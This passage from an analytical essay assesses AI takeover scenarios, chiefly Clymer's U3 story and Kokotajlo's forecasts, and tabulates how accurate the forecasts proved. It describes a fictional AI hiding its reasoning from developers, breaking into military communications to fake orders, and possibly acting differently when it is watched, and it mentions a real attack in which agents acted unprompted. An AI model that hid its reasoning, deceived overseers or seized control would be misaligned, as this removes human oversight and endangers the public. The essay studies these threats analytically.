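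Just after U3 secures its computers, Clymer interrupts the story to admit that writing it had become difficult. He was 22, had hardly studied biology since school, and was trying to plan a war for something far more intelligent than himself. He could have written that U3 won because it was so clever, but he found this "superintelligence of the gaps" unsatisfying. He continued the story but warned that his guesses were probably "wildly off".

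Clymer still doesn't explain how U3 got the authentication codes for the faked order. The officer who receives the order checks the codes, and they match, but Clymer writes only that breaking into military communications was easy enough for U3. Similarly, the scenario about the profit-maximising model describes the first day of hacking in detail, but gives only a few lines to the design of robots that can replace people.

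Both stories become vague at the point where a system has to turn control of computers into physical power, which is also where Steckler sees the greatest obstacles. This vagueness is only weak evidence for or against a route to physical power. It could mean that no route exists, but Yudkowsky's argument gives us reason to expect it even if one does, because that is where the system would have to be cleverest. We can still use the gaps to find questions for people who know about military codes or robot factories.

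A story can also give people signs to watch for, even if the whole story is unlikely to come true. U3's plot depends on its developers being unable to read its reasoning. The agents in the July attack still wrote out their reasoning in words. If a leading lab switched to reasoning that people can't read, one of the conditions in Clymer's story would be met. Another sign would be safety experiments that give different results when people repeat them on computers the model can't reach.

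### How Kokotajlo's stories turned out

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) marked its claims about the first three years:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The evaluator spent about an hour on the marking and relied mostly on intuition, so the totals are rough. They are still a very good result for a story about a field that changed so much. Nobody should expect every claim in such a story to be right. Kokotajlo got 54 per cent right, and if 35 independent claims each had that chance of coming true, all of them would come true about once in two billion attempts.

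His best predictions were about how the technology would develop. He expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then have them write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine them into what he called "bureaucracies", now called agent frameworks. He wrote that in 2025, running models for longer would matter more than making them bigger, which fits the rise of reasoning models. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026 and no effect on economic growth by then. His forecast of hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users was too low. He admits he was lucky to get some of the years exactly right.

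Some of the story's predictions were wrong. It had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that this happened in late 2022. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to divide the internet, with liberals and conservatives using separate sets of technology by 2026. He told Collier that he still thinks the methods are technically possible, but that he was probably wrong about how people would use them. The evaluator also had the impression that his technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society.

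One of Kokotajlo's mistaken technical predictions bears directly on OmegaStar. He correctly predicted that there would be agents, but he was wrong about how companies would build them. He thought capable agents would come from training language models on games, and chose Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as the likely test. A program called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, three years earlier than in his story, but companies trained the agents of 2025 on programming, mathematics and web research rather than on games. Processing video is expensive, and an assistant that plays Minecraft would bring in little extra money.

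The forecasts in his second story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), are easier to check because many of them are numbers. The story follows an invented company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research. It has two endings, one in which the race to build better AI continues and one in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and his four co-authors chose 2027 because they considered it the single most likely year for such events, though they thought a later date was more likely than not. They were much less sure of everything after 2026, when the effects of AI on its own development would begin to compound.

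Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on their numerical measures was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. In July they raised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, events that the story fits into a year would take about eighteen months. The average covers large differences between measures:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
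|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue rate in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading AI company's annual revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* compares many people's forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd put *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

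AI improved at mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. Todd had expected it to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the typical respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd points out that OpenAI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than expected.

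Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. In a survey of predictions for 2025, they expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 per cent by the end of the year, but it reached 81. Most also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and jobs, and so far they have been right. The evidence that people underestimate AI is therefore stronger for mathematics and company revenue than for the wider economy.

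Even the forecasters behind *AI 2027* keep revising their forecasts. During 2025, they moved their expected dates later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his middle estimate for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to AI research was behind the story's schedule. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put it five months ahead.

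The November figure depends on METR's estimates of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. From these, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

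### Whether a good record extends to takeover

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his first story should make people believe his second. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he replied. *AI 2027* covers fewer years, but its accuracy depends on more technological changes, including large groups of cooperating agents, models that keep learning while in use, and AI that rapidly improves itself. Large groups of agents had appeared by July 2026.

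Good forecasts of capability give some support to the rest of a story, because they suggest that the forecaster understands the field. But they can't settle a disagreement between people who made the same forecasts. If two researchers both predicted every test score correctly, but one puts the chance of a takeover at 50 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, the scores give us no reason to prefer either estimate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a similar disagreement between Lifland and the company Mechanize. They disagree less about how fast models will improve on tests than about what those improvements mean for reaching human-level AI.

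The parts of a takeover story about motives are also much harder to check. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that we can compare revenue and test scores with the forecast, but can't confirm that a model was "aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Kokotajlo's few forecasts of this kind have done fairly well. In 2021 he predicted that researchers would build situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, and that people would argue about the confusing results. This happened often in 2025. But he was predicting what researchers would do, and left open whether the AI systems would turn out to be treacherous.

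A takeover also depends on how governments, companies and the public react, and Kokotajlo's record is weaker on society than on technology. His forecast about propaganda failed even though he thinks the technology was good enough. A story in which officials ignore warnings, or a company keeps using a suspicious model because its rivals are close behind, relies on the same kind of judgement about how people will behave.

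According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could potentially take over within six to twelve months. Christiano and the *AI 2027* forecasters both want companies to pause. Lifland and colleagues predict a faster schedule and separately claim that companies are not on track to make such systems safe. METR's measurement supports the schedule but not the claim about safety, so someone could accept every number in their forecast and still expect people to keep control.

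The July attack is more relevant to that claim than any test score because it showed what agents did without being told to. *AI 2027* describes nothing like it in its account of 2026.
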